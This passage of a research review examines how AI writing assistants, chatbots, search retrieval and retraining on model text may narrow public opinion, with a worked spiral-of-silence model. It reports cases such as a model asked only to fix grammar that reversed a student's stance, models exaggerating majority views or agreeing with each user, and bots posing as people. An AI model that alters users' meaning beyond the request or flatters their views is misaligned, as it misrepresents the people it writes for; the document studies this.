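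Inoshita and colleagues studied the structure of arguments by having GPT-5 mini revise 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college, then having GPT-5 score every version. The essays became much more alike in how well their paragraphs connected, with the variance falling by 68% to 78%. Most teachers would welcome this convergence, because the weaker essays improved more. After a plain request for improvement, the weakest third on this measure rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, while the strongest third rose from 3.49 to 4.12.

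The essays came to differ more, however, in how many viewpoints they covered and how well they combined them. The effect on depth of reasoning depended on the instructions. Variance in depth fell by about half when the model was simply asked to improve the essay or rewrite it in its own way, but rose by 89% when it was asked to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments. Students who ask for help with their reasoning may therefore get more varied results than students who ask for a better essay.

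These scores measure how many viewpoints an essay contains, but not which ones. If all 1,375 essays gained the same rebuttal, each would score higher, while the collection as a whole might contain fewer viewpoints. No students took part in the revision, so none could reject a point they disagreed with.

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), 247 people wrote an argumentative and a creative piece, with about five minutes for each. Some wrote alone, and others had a chatbot that commented on their drafts in messages of up to 50 words. Another model extracted the main points of each essay, and the researchers measured how similar these were across writers. The average similarity was 0.748 for people with one chatbot and 0.735 for people writing alone. This difference was probably not due to chance, but few readers would notice it. The chatbots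 offered suggestions rather than drafts, so the result is weak evidence about people who let a model write most of the text.

Peer reviews of scientific papers also provide evidence about arguments outside the laboratory. A detection program classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, as machine-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 of these with 9,000 human reviews of the same papers. Human reviewers commented more often on clarity and relevance, while the machine-generated reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability. The machine-generated reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10.

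Both reviews in each pair were of the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain these results. All these concerns are reasonable for a reviewer to raise, but as the share of machine-generated reviews grows, researchers will hear less about whether their papers are clear. However, models wrote nearly all of these reviews, so the comparison is closer to the one between human and model essays on newspaper debates than to ordinary co-writing.

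### Stance

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 Americans each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write unaided and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they wished. Of these 55, 28 used it for information or advice, or hardly at all, and 27 relied on it for much of their text. Another model then classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral.

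The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote unaided. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the unaided essays were neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be. The heavy users were as satisfied with their essays as the unaided writers were, but found them less creative and much less in their own voice.

The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm view about money may have been more likely to let the model write for them, and the researchers did not ask for anyone's opinion beforehand. A fair comparison would include all 55 people with access. If the 28 lighter users stayed neutral as often as the unaided writers, the increase across all 55 would be about 34%, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a study of 100 people. A neutral essay also doesn't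 necessarily hide an opinion, because "it depends" is a sensible answer to a question about money and happiness.

#### Edits that change a conclusion

In a separate test, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays that students wrote in 2021 for or against self-driving cars. Each student had revised their essay after getting expert advice. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same advice to three models, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting its grammar. The students' revisions changed the essays' meaning slightly and in various directions. The models' edits changed it more, and mostly in the same direction. The researchers describe this as a move towards support for self-driving cars, but they did not count how many essays changed sides.

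One student wrote that the advantages of the cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku was told to revise the grammar, but its version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It still said that America was not ready, but only until the cars could be introduced efficiently. A reader of the edited version would think the sceptical student supported the cars and was impatient for them to be introduced.

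Requests for grammar corrections had a small average effect. Without the expert's advice, they moved essays by 0.04 to 0.05 on the researchers' measure of meaning for the two models with reported figures, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for what the researchers call a minimal edit. For the "minimal" edit, the researchers told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which most people would consider a major edit.

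On another version of the measure, corrections made with the expert's advice changed the meaning about three times as much as corrections made without it. The advice covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so the models may have followed it instead of correcting only grammar. Asking a model only to check a letter's grammar is therefore much less likely to change its meaning than asking for a rewrite, though it still can.

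#### Opinions that look stronger

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found that AI help made opinions look stronger. Their experiments involved 2,939 British writers and 11,091 readers. In the main experiment, 1,501 writers each rated their agreement with three political propositions from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's own text, and the writer could edit that paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

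Writers changed the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually slightly. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. In just over half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own did.

Readers who didn't know a model was involved rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes of the text and its writer. With the model's help, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, as well as clearer, more optimistic and less angry. On 22 of the 29 attributes, ratings varied less from writer to writer when people used AI than when they wrote alone.

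Much of this convergence came from people whose own paragraphs had seemed least confident. They gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who had seemed most confident gained 2.6. Part of this difference is probably regression to the mean, since a paragraph that happened to get harsh readers the first time would tend to do better with new readers even if the model had changed nothing.

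In this study, AI assistance made writers on opposite sides of an issue appear further apart. If a supporter's apparent position moves from 70 to 74.5 and an opponent's from 30 to 25.5, the gap between them grows from 40 to 49 points. The AI-assisted paragraphs also changed readers' own opinions by 1.4 points more than unaided ones, mainly where the model had most changed readers' impression of the writer. This seems to help people in a minority more than it harms them, although people in the majority get the same help.

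#### Why one study found neutrality and the other extremity

The two experiments seem to conflict, perhaps because their writers had different instructions. Röttger and colleagues had every writer take a position, and the model always received it in some form before writing. Abdulhai and colleagues asked an open question, so heavy users could request an essay without saying what they thought. The essay's position could then come from the model's default answer, which often weighs both sides. This difference would produce forceful essays in Röttger's study and neutral ones in Abdulhai's. The influence of a writer's stated position also fits the experiment with one-sided assistants for writing about social media, in which GPT-3 abandoned its assigned side when a writer argued strongly for the other.

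The amount of text the model wrote explains the conflict less well, because the striking results in both studies come from texts that a model had largely written. But it affects the size of the distortion. Averaged over 20 of the attributes, readers' impressions shifted by 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's numerical rating to work from, and by about half as much when it was improving or rewriting a full paragraph. In the trial on money and happiness, people who only consulted the model wrote essays much like those of the unaided group.

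The studies also differed in their topics and in who judged the texts, so this explanation is unproven. Researchers could test it by giving the same people the same question and varying only whether they state a position before the model starts writing.

If the explanation is right, a writing assistant's effect on minority positions depends on how sure people are before they start. Someone who tells the model that she opposes the death penalty will probably get a letter that is firmer than her own. Someone with doubts he has never put into words, who asks for "a letter about the death penalty", may get a balanced one and send it. Noelle-Neumann's hard core would sound firmer, while hesitant members of the minority, who in her theory are the most likely to fall silent, would seem neutral.

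### People who might not have written at all

Comparing assisted and unassisted texts leaves out the texts that people would never have written without help. Some people keep quiet because they expect to sound foolish, whether or not they think they are outnumbered, like the anxious communicators in Juncosa Calahorrano's experiment. An assistant could also serve the articulation function for people whose opinions the media ignore, by giving them words to express those opinions.

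Röttger and colleagues found some support for this idea. Perceived confidence rose most among writers who had seemed least confident. The odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were also about four times as high for assisted writers. An immigrant who opposes a local policy might well feel freer to object if her letter no longer revealed that English was her second language.

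Even equal help for both sides could weaken a spiral of silence. In the town of 100 adults that splits evenly over the death penalty, 40 supporters and 20 opponents speak up. If an assistant persuades half of the silent people on each side to write, 5 more supporters and 15 more opponents join in, for totals of 45 and 35. The gap narrows because the quieter side had more silent people to begin with. The letters may all sound alike, but readers would still get a better idea of how the town is divided.

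A writing assistant can help silent people speak up only if they are silent because they lack words or confidence. It can't make neighbours less disapproving, and someone who fears their disapproval will not publish a letter just because it is well written. No one has shown that writing assistants bring more people into public debate. The participants in all these experiments had agreed to write, many of them for pay, so the experiments could not test whether someone who usually stays silent would speak up.

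Relying on the tool may also do harm. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people who wrote with a single chatbot were the least confident about writing well on their own afterwards. And if readers come to assume that fluent letters are machine-written, they may discount all of them, including letters from people who could not have written one without help.

### Changing the tool

The simplest remedy is for people to write a draft before they ask for help. In Röttger and colleagues' study, this roughly halved the distortion compared with giving the model only a rating. But it requires most of the work that people use a model to avoid.

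Telling writers about the distortion did not help. In a follow-up with 669 people, Röttger and colleagues showed some of them notices, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers edited the model's text no more often and preferred it to their own about as often as before. When the model was given a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, the apparent shift towards extremity was 6.2 points, compared with 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

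Choosing among several drafts worked better. The researchers trained one program to predict how extreme a model's paragraph would seem to readers, and another to predict, from a writer's listed reasons, how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have seemed. The model wrote several drafts for each writer, and the system selected the one closest to the writer's predicted stance. It penalised exaggeration more heavily than moderation because more writers had objected to exaggeration. This cut the shift towards extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4.

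The selection step reduced the share of writers who preferred the AI paragraph to their own from 58.9% to 48.8%. Readers who find a paragraph more extreme also tend to find it more confident and clearer, so making the paragraphs seem less extreme also made them seem less confident and clear. Writers like to seem confident and clear, so developers have little commercial reason to adopt the selection step.

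The system is also less accurate for individuals than for the group. The two programs were off by an average of 6 and 9 points on new texts, while the distortion they were correcting averaged about 7. Some writers probably got a draft further from their own stance than they would have without the correction.

#### Two assistants

Kumar and colleagues gave a third group of writers two chatbots, Claude and ChatGPT, with different jobs. For argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence. The similarity of ideas across these writers was 0.737, almost the same as for people writing alone (0.735) and lower than for people with one chatbot (0.748), though the difference between one chatbot and two was not statistically significant. Writers with two chatbots also more often reported feeling overwhelmed or confused.

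The researchers changed the number of models and their jobs at the same time, so their result doesn't show which change mattered. Using models from several companies may not be enough, since five different models mostly made the same arguments in their essays on newspaper debates. Giving a single model the job of raising objections might work as well, and it would be easier to offer.

#### A map of the common answers

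Another approach is to show people how common a model's suggestion is. In *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026), a system generates 12 answers to the user's request and maps them by meaning, with a yellow zone where they cluster. The user can move a slider to get text further from that zone. At the slider's strong setting, new answers were between 85% and 167% further from the model's typical answer than ordinary ones. In a small study, 16 people rated these texts as more useful than ordinary answers, on average 3.60 versus 3.10 out of 5. The texts were for creative, technical and brainstorming tasks, not political ones.

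Before the researchers explained the yellow zone, only four of the 16 participants understood that it marked the most common answers. Six thought it marked the best ones. If people made the same mistake when writing about a political issue, a tool for avoiding the consensus could push them towards it. Khan and Wester recommend labels that distinguish "common" from "good". But even with clear labels, users might mistake what one model tends to write for public opinion. Avoiding the common answer is also the wrong goal for writing about politics, because many people hold common opinions and want to express them.

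## Whether the effects feed on themselves

Suppose 40 people in a town oppose the death penalty, 20 of them talk about it, and language models lead three of those 20 to stop. If the other 17 keep talking, public debate narrows once. The effect becomes a spiral only if some of the 17 go quiet because they now hear less agreement.

This feedback could happen in three ways. In the conversation loop, people hear a view less often, conclude that it is rare and voice it less themselves. In the search loop, people publish pages that a model wrote, and chatbots and search engines use those pages for later answers. In the retraining loop, developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote or influenced. Only the conversation loop is the process Noelle-Neumann described. The other two can make a view scarcer in public text without anyone deciding to keep quiet.

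### A worked example of the conversation loop

Nobody has measured the conversation loop with a language model in it, so this calculation is an illustration with invented settings. In a town of 100 adults, 40 oppose the death penalty, and nobody changes their mind. Let h = 0.4 be the share who oppose it, x the opponents' share of everything people say on the subject, and c the share of the town that people believe is opposed. Someone whose side seems to have support c speaks up with probability q(c) = 0.2 + 0.6c. A person who feels completely alone therefore speaks 20% of the time, and one who thinks everybody agrees speaks 80% of the time. After each round, the opponents' new share is

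x = h·q(c) / [h·q(c) + (1 − h)·q(1 − c)]

which is the number of opponents who speak divided by everyone who speaks.

Without a language model, people judge opinion in the town by the remarks they hear, so c = x. If everyone is equally likely to speak at first, opponents make 40% of the remarks. In the next round, opponents speak with probability 0.44 and supporters with probability 0.56, so the opponents' share drops to 34.4%. Opponents then seem rarer and speak less, and their share eventually settles at 27.9%.

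Suppose that 30% of people's impression comes from a model that learned from the town's remarks and exaggerates the majority, as preference training can. If opponents make a share x of the remarks, the model's answers give their view a share g(x) = x⁵ / [x⁵ + (1 − x)⁵], so people's impression of the opponents' share is c = 0.7x + 0.3g(x). When opponents make 40% of the remarks, the model gives their view 12% of the space. Their share of remarks falls to 29.8% after one round and settles at 21.4%. About 12 of the 40 opponents still speak, compared with 15 without the model.

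Much of this fall is a one-off effect. If the opponents' share has already settled at 27.9% when the model arrives, it falls 4.1 points in the first round, to 23.8%. People's reactions to that fall lower it by another 2.4 points over later rounds. Each drop is a little over a third of the one before, so the spiral dies out.

The table shows where the opponents' share settles under other assumptions. The "strong" column uses the response above, and the "weak" column uses q(c) = 0.4 + 0.2c. The "average" column uses q(c) = 0.325 + 0.35c, which reproduces the average correlation of .10 between feeling supported and speaking up.

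| Source of people's impression | Weak response | Average response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what people say | 37.7% | 35.1% | 27.9% |
| 10% from a model that exaggerates the majority | 36.9% | 33.7% | 25.3% |
| 30% from a model that exaggerates the majority | 35.5% | 31.0% | 21.4% |
| 30% from a model that gives both sides equal space | 38.5% | 37.0% | 33.5% |
| 30% from a model that agrees with each user | 38.6% | 37.3% | 35.0% |

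The strength of people's response matters most. The model that exaggerates the majority lowers opponents' share by about two points if the response is weak, four if it is average and six and a half if it is strong. In the average case, two fewer of the 40 opponents speak. The model's influence also matters, but how far it exaggerates matters less. When the response is strong, raising the exponent from 5 to 10 leaves opponents' share at 21.4%, because the model was already giving them almost no space. Lowering the exponent to 2 gives 23.3%.

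A model whose answers match the split in public opinion has no effect, and one that gives both sides equal space helps the minority. Since chatbots often present both sides of a moral question, the direction of the effect depends on what users infer from such an answer. The last row assumes that users take the model's agreement as a sign of public support, which many probably don't.

Nobody knows what fraction of people's impression of public opinion comes from language models, and the correlation of .10 may not be causal. The length of a round is unknown, so the example does not show whether the process takes weeks or decades. The example also assumes that people never account for others' silence, although Americans in the experiments by Morales and Samahita partly did.

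### Networks and bots

The worked example assumes that everyone hears the same mix of opinions. In *Modelling Spirals of Silence and Echo Chambers*, simulated people learn from their contacts in a network. Speaking is rewarding when a contact voices agreement and unpleasant when a contact voices disagreement, and people stop speaking when they expect a bad experience. In one version, 100 people hold the minority view and 200 hold the majority view, and each person has about 15 randomly chosen contacts. In the end, about 7% of the minority speak, compared with over 99% of the majority.

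Closer ties within the minority can reverse this. If each minority member has about 20 like-minded contacts instead of five, three outcomes are stable: the majority silences the minority, the minority silences the majority, or both keep speaking. With about 35, the minority always speaks and the majority may fall silent. If both sides mix mainly with people who agree with them, both keep speaking.

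Separate communities can therefore help unpopular views survive. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, found that an opinion was less likely to disappear when a network was split into many small communities, and more likely to disappear when those communities had more links between them. Castillo and Cozzo (2025), in *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics*, varied how often a person's contacts also knew one another. A moderate level of these connections helped the minority speak, but a high level entrenched the majority.

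None of these simulations includes a chatbot, but they suggest that a widely used one might act like extra links between communities and make a society-wide spiral more likely. For example, if people in a close-knit religious group all ask the same model about abortion, they all get the same view from outside the group.

Programs that pose as people affect the discussion more directly. In simulations reported in *Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019), bots that made up only 2% to 4% of a highly polarised network could tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases. Their influence depended on their position in the network and on its density. Position mattered for people too, since the best-connected participant decided the final consensus 60% to 70% of the time. *The strength of weak bots*, another simulation study, suggests that bots can spread falsehoods even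 with little direct contact with users.

These bots push one side in public, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers privately and often agrees with the user. The simulations are therefore more relevant to campaigns that use language models to write thousands of comments than to people asking a chatbot for advice. The link between being in the majority and speaking is also much stronger in the simulations than in surveys. In the network with 100 minority members, 7% of the minority and 99% of the majority spoke, which corresponds to a correlation of about .94, compared with .10 in surveys.

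### Simulations in which language models play the people

Some researchers replace programmed rules with language models. Zhong and colleagues had 100 copies of a model, called agents, rate a film one after another on a scale from 1 to 10. Some agents received a persona, meaning a description of a character's occupation, interests and background. Some saw a history signal, the average of all earlier ratings. The researchers chose films released after January 12, 2025, so that the models would not know them from training.

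When agents had both a persona and the history signal, their ratings differed at first, but once one side gained a small lead, later agents increasingly joined it. With history alone, the earliest ratings fixed the outcome and little changed afterwards. With personas alone, ratings stayed mixed, and with neither, agents defaulted to favourable ratings. So the majority grew only when agents started with different inclinations and could also see what others had chosen.

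The experiment is weak evidence about people keeping quiet, because every agent had to give a rating. An agent in the minority could conform but not fall silent, and nobody checked whether it had a private opinion that differed from its rating. The agents also saw the exact average, whereas people have to guess what others think. Few people risk being shunned for their opinion of a film. The results are more relevant to websites where many reviewers are language models.

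Qiu and colleagues added a central adviser to a similar simulation. They gave 100 agents opinions on topics from r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the adviser, a language model, summarised all the agents' opinions. The agents, who believed the adviser was an expert, then revised their own. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the range. The researchers had told the agents how much to trust the adviser, so the simulation shows what could happen if people trusted a model that much.

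### Whether people pick up a biased system's errors

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed in experiments with 1,401 participants that people can learn a bias from a machine that learned it from other people. In one experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

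Another group then did the same task with the program's help. On their own, they had chosen "sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next 300 trials, they answered, saw the program's answer and could then change their own. Their initial answers drifted towards the program's bias, averaging 56.3% "sad" over those trials and reaching 61.4% at the end. The bias did not grow when people took the program's place. People who had learned from the first group's answers chose "sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as that group, and the people who then saw these answers did not become more biased.

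The program exaggerated most when its training answers were least consistent. It reproduced a 3-point tilt towards "sad" when trained on correct answers, but chose "sad" every time when trained on random answers with the same tilt. With nothing else to go on, the more common answer is always the better guess. A moral question on which people disagree is similar, because you can't tell from the question alone which side a person will take. Preference training can have the same effect on a language model.

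This experiment covers two steps of a feedback loop, from people to a machine and from the machine to other people. The researchers did not train a second program on the participants' shifted judgments to see whether the bias would keep growing. The task also had a correct answer, so people had reason to trust a program that seemed good at it, a reason they lack when deciding whether abortion is wrong. The researchers measured changes in judgment, so the results support feedback through opinion shift rather than through silence.

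### Search engines and chatbots that favour model-written text

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026), who work at a marketing firm, simulated what happens when a model finds pages based on its own answers. They took the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI summaries had cited for a question and had a model write ten answers from them. They then had the model expand some of these answers into articles, used the articles to supplement or replace the original pages, and repeated the process.

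After repeated rounds, 79.6% of the 1,528 simulations had collapsed, meaning that all ten answers named the same things or said essentially the same thing. In the most realistic version, where the new articles competed with the original pages in a search, between 74% and 83% of simulations collapsed. Without new articles, the answers varied as much as before.

The loop did not always favour the most popular answer. When asked for the best video games of all time, the model first named Half-Life in all ten answers, but by the tenth round the game had disappeared from its answers. Nine runs of a question about the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site, ended with different sets of names.

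Druck and Smith compare the process to rolling a die ten times and then reweighting it to match the results. There is a 73% chance that at least one number never comes up in the ten rolls, and after the reweighting it never can. Rare answers are the most likely to vanish this way, but chance also plays a large part. Searches are especially vulnerable because an answer draws on only a few pages.

In June 2026, 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for such questions appeared to be wholly or partly machine-written, up from 38.9% in January. But most of those pages were probably not based on ChatGPT's own earlier answers to the same questions. The simulations also added no new human writing, and the questions were about topics such as products and personal branding. Nobody has run the experiment on questions about abortion or immigration.

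Search engines can also give machine-written pages disproportionate prominence. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, added model-written pages to ten ordinary web pages for each of 1,000 questions. When half the pages were model-written, so were 68% to 76% of the top ten results, depending on the ranking method. When two-thirds were model-written, so were about 80% of the top ten. The accuracy of the answers stayed around 70%, so users would have had little reason to notice. But the researchers had told the model to write like a specialist in search rankings, so ordinary model-written pages may rank lower.

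Chen, He and colleagues (2024) proposed the idea of a spiral of silence in search in *Spiral of Silence: How is Large Language Model Killing Information Retrieval?*. They had five models answer factual questions, added the answers to the searchable text and repeated the process. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. Part of this is arithmetic, because if every round added five texts for each question, there were 50 after ten rounds, enough to fill every place. The human texts were still there, further down the list, and nobody had stopped writing. The study measured how similar the wording of the results was, not which opinions they contained.

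Several studies have found that search systems built on neural networks rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, traced this bias to the systems' training. One system, Contriever, initially ranked human-written passages higher. On a set of scientific claims, its score for finding the right passage first was 27.7 for human-written text and 22.7 for machine-written text. After training on a standard collection of search questions, the scores were 24.0 and 31.0. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that the bias arises because superficial features of the text in such training data happen to correlate with relevance.

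Developers could therefore reduce the preference for machine-written pages by changing the training data. The preference harms a minority position only if those pages leave it out. An opponent of the death penalty who publishes an essay written with a model's help would benefit from the preference.

### Retraining on model-written text

A similar loss can occur when developers train new models on the output of older ones. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on their own output produce less varied text, and eventually text that no longer resembles the original data, a process called model collapse. Jarvis and colleagues argue that model collapse threatens marginalised viewpoints most, because they are already rare in the data and so disappear first.

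Jarvis and colleagues also point out that researchers use the term for several effects, and that the most dramatic failures often come from an unrealistic set-up in which each model's output replaces all earlier data. Suppose 10% of human writing on an issue expresses a certain view, and every model gives that view only a fifth of its share of the training text. If each new model trains only on the previous model's output, the view's share of the training text falls from 10% to 2%, then to 0.4%, and soon to almost nothing.

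In practice, developers mix human-written and machine-written text. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that machines had generated about 30% of the content on the internet by 2025. With that mix, the view's share of the training text falls to 7.6% in the next round and settles at about 7.4%. If half the text is machine-written, it settles at 5.6%, and if 90% is, at 1.2%. So the proportion of machine-written text matters far more than the number of rounds, as long as people keep writing about the view as often as before. If they hear it less and write about it less, the conversation loop would also shrink the view's share of human-written text.

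Qiu and colleagues analysed a loop of this kind mathematically, using one model and N − 1 people who are trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person combines their own observations with the model's answer, and the model learns from everybody's resulting beliefs. People don't realise that the model's answer already reflects their earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The model then learns from their overconfident beliefs and passes the overconfidence on.

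The outcome depends on λ₁, the weight the language model gives each person's belief, and λ₂, the weight people give the model's. A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, where N counts the people and the model, everyone becomes certain of a wrong answer. Otherwise, they gradually find the right one. With 100 people, the product is greater than 1 if both weights exceed 0.1.

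That low threshold assumes that the language model gives each of many people substantial weight. If it divides a total weight of 1 equally among them, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the language model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that trust in each person usually shrinks as a group grows. In their mathematical model, a wrong answer is a false estimate of a quantity, which has no exact equivalent in a moral disagreement.

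The researchers also looked for the loop in about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through another website. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell after version changes, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

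Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version of a chatbot may change what people use it for without changing what they think. What people type to a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they say in public, so the data can't show whether anyone fell silent.

### What could interrupt the loops

Developers can weaken the retraining loop by keeping older human text, removing copies and limiting the amount of machine-written material in their training data. This is a good reason to doubt that commercial models will collapse as the experimental ones did. But careless filtering may also discard unusual human writing, including the views it was meant to protect. Choosing training data also does nothing about the search loop, because chatbots that search the web draw on whatever is there.

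Frequent model changes could also help. Developers may correct a lean in the next version, and the variety of models' claims rose between 2022 and 2025. But a new version can also absorb text that its predecessors influenced, so frequent updates could speed up the retraining loop. Switching to another company's model may not help much with the search loop. In Druck and Smith's simulations that replaced one original page per round, answers collapsed for all three companies' models, in 69% to 98% of cases.

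Personalisation might split public discourse into groups instead of narrowing it. Qiu and colleagues say that developers mostly train models on all users' combined preferences, and that tailoring a model to each user would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In the network simulations, unpopular views survived when groups were separated in this way. In the worked example, a model that agreed with everyone raised the opponents' share from 27.9% to 35.0%. People might then speak more freely but know less about what the other side thinks. Personalisation would also do little for someone who never mentions an unpopular view to the chatbot.

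Finally, some people keep speaking however outnumbered they feel. In the worked example, 20% would speak even if they thought nobody agreed with them, so opponents of the death penalty would still make 14.3% of the remarks if the whole town believed that nobody opposed it. Without such people, for example if the chance of speaking rose from zero to 100% with perceived support (q(c) = c), the opponents' share would fall every round until nobody voiced their view, with or without a language model. A language model could make it harder for Noelle-Neumann's hard core to reverse a spiral by leaving their arguments out of its answers.
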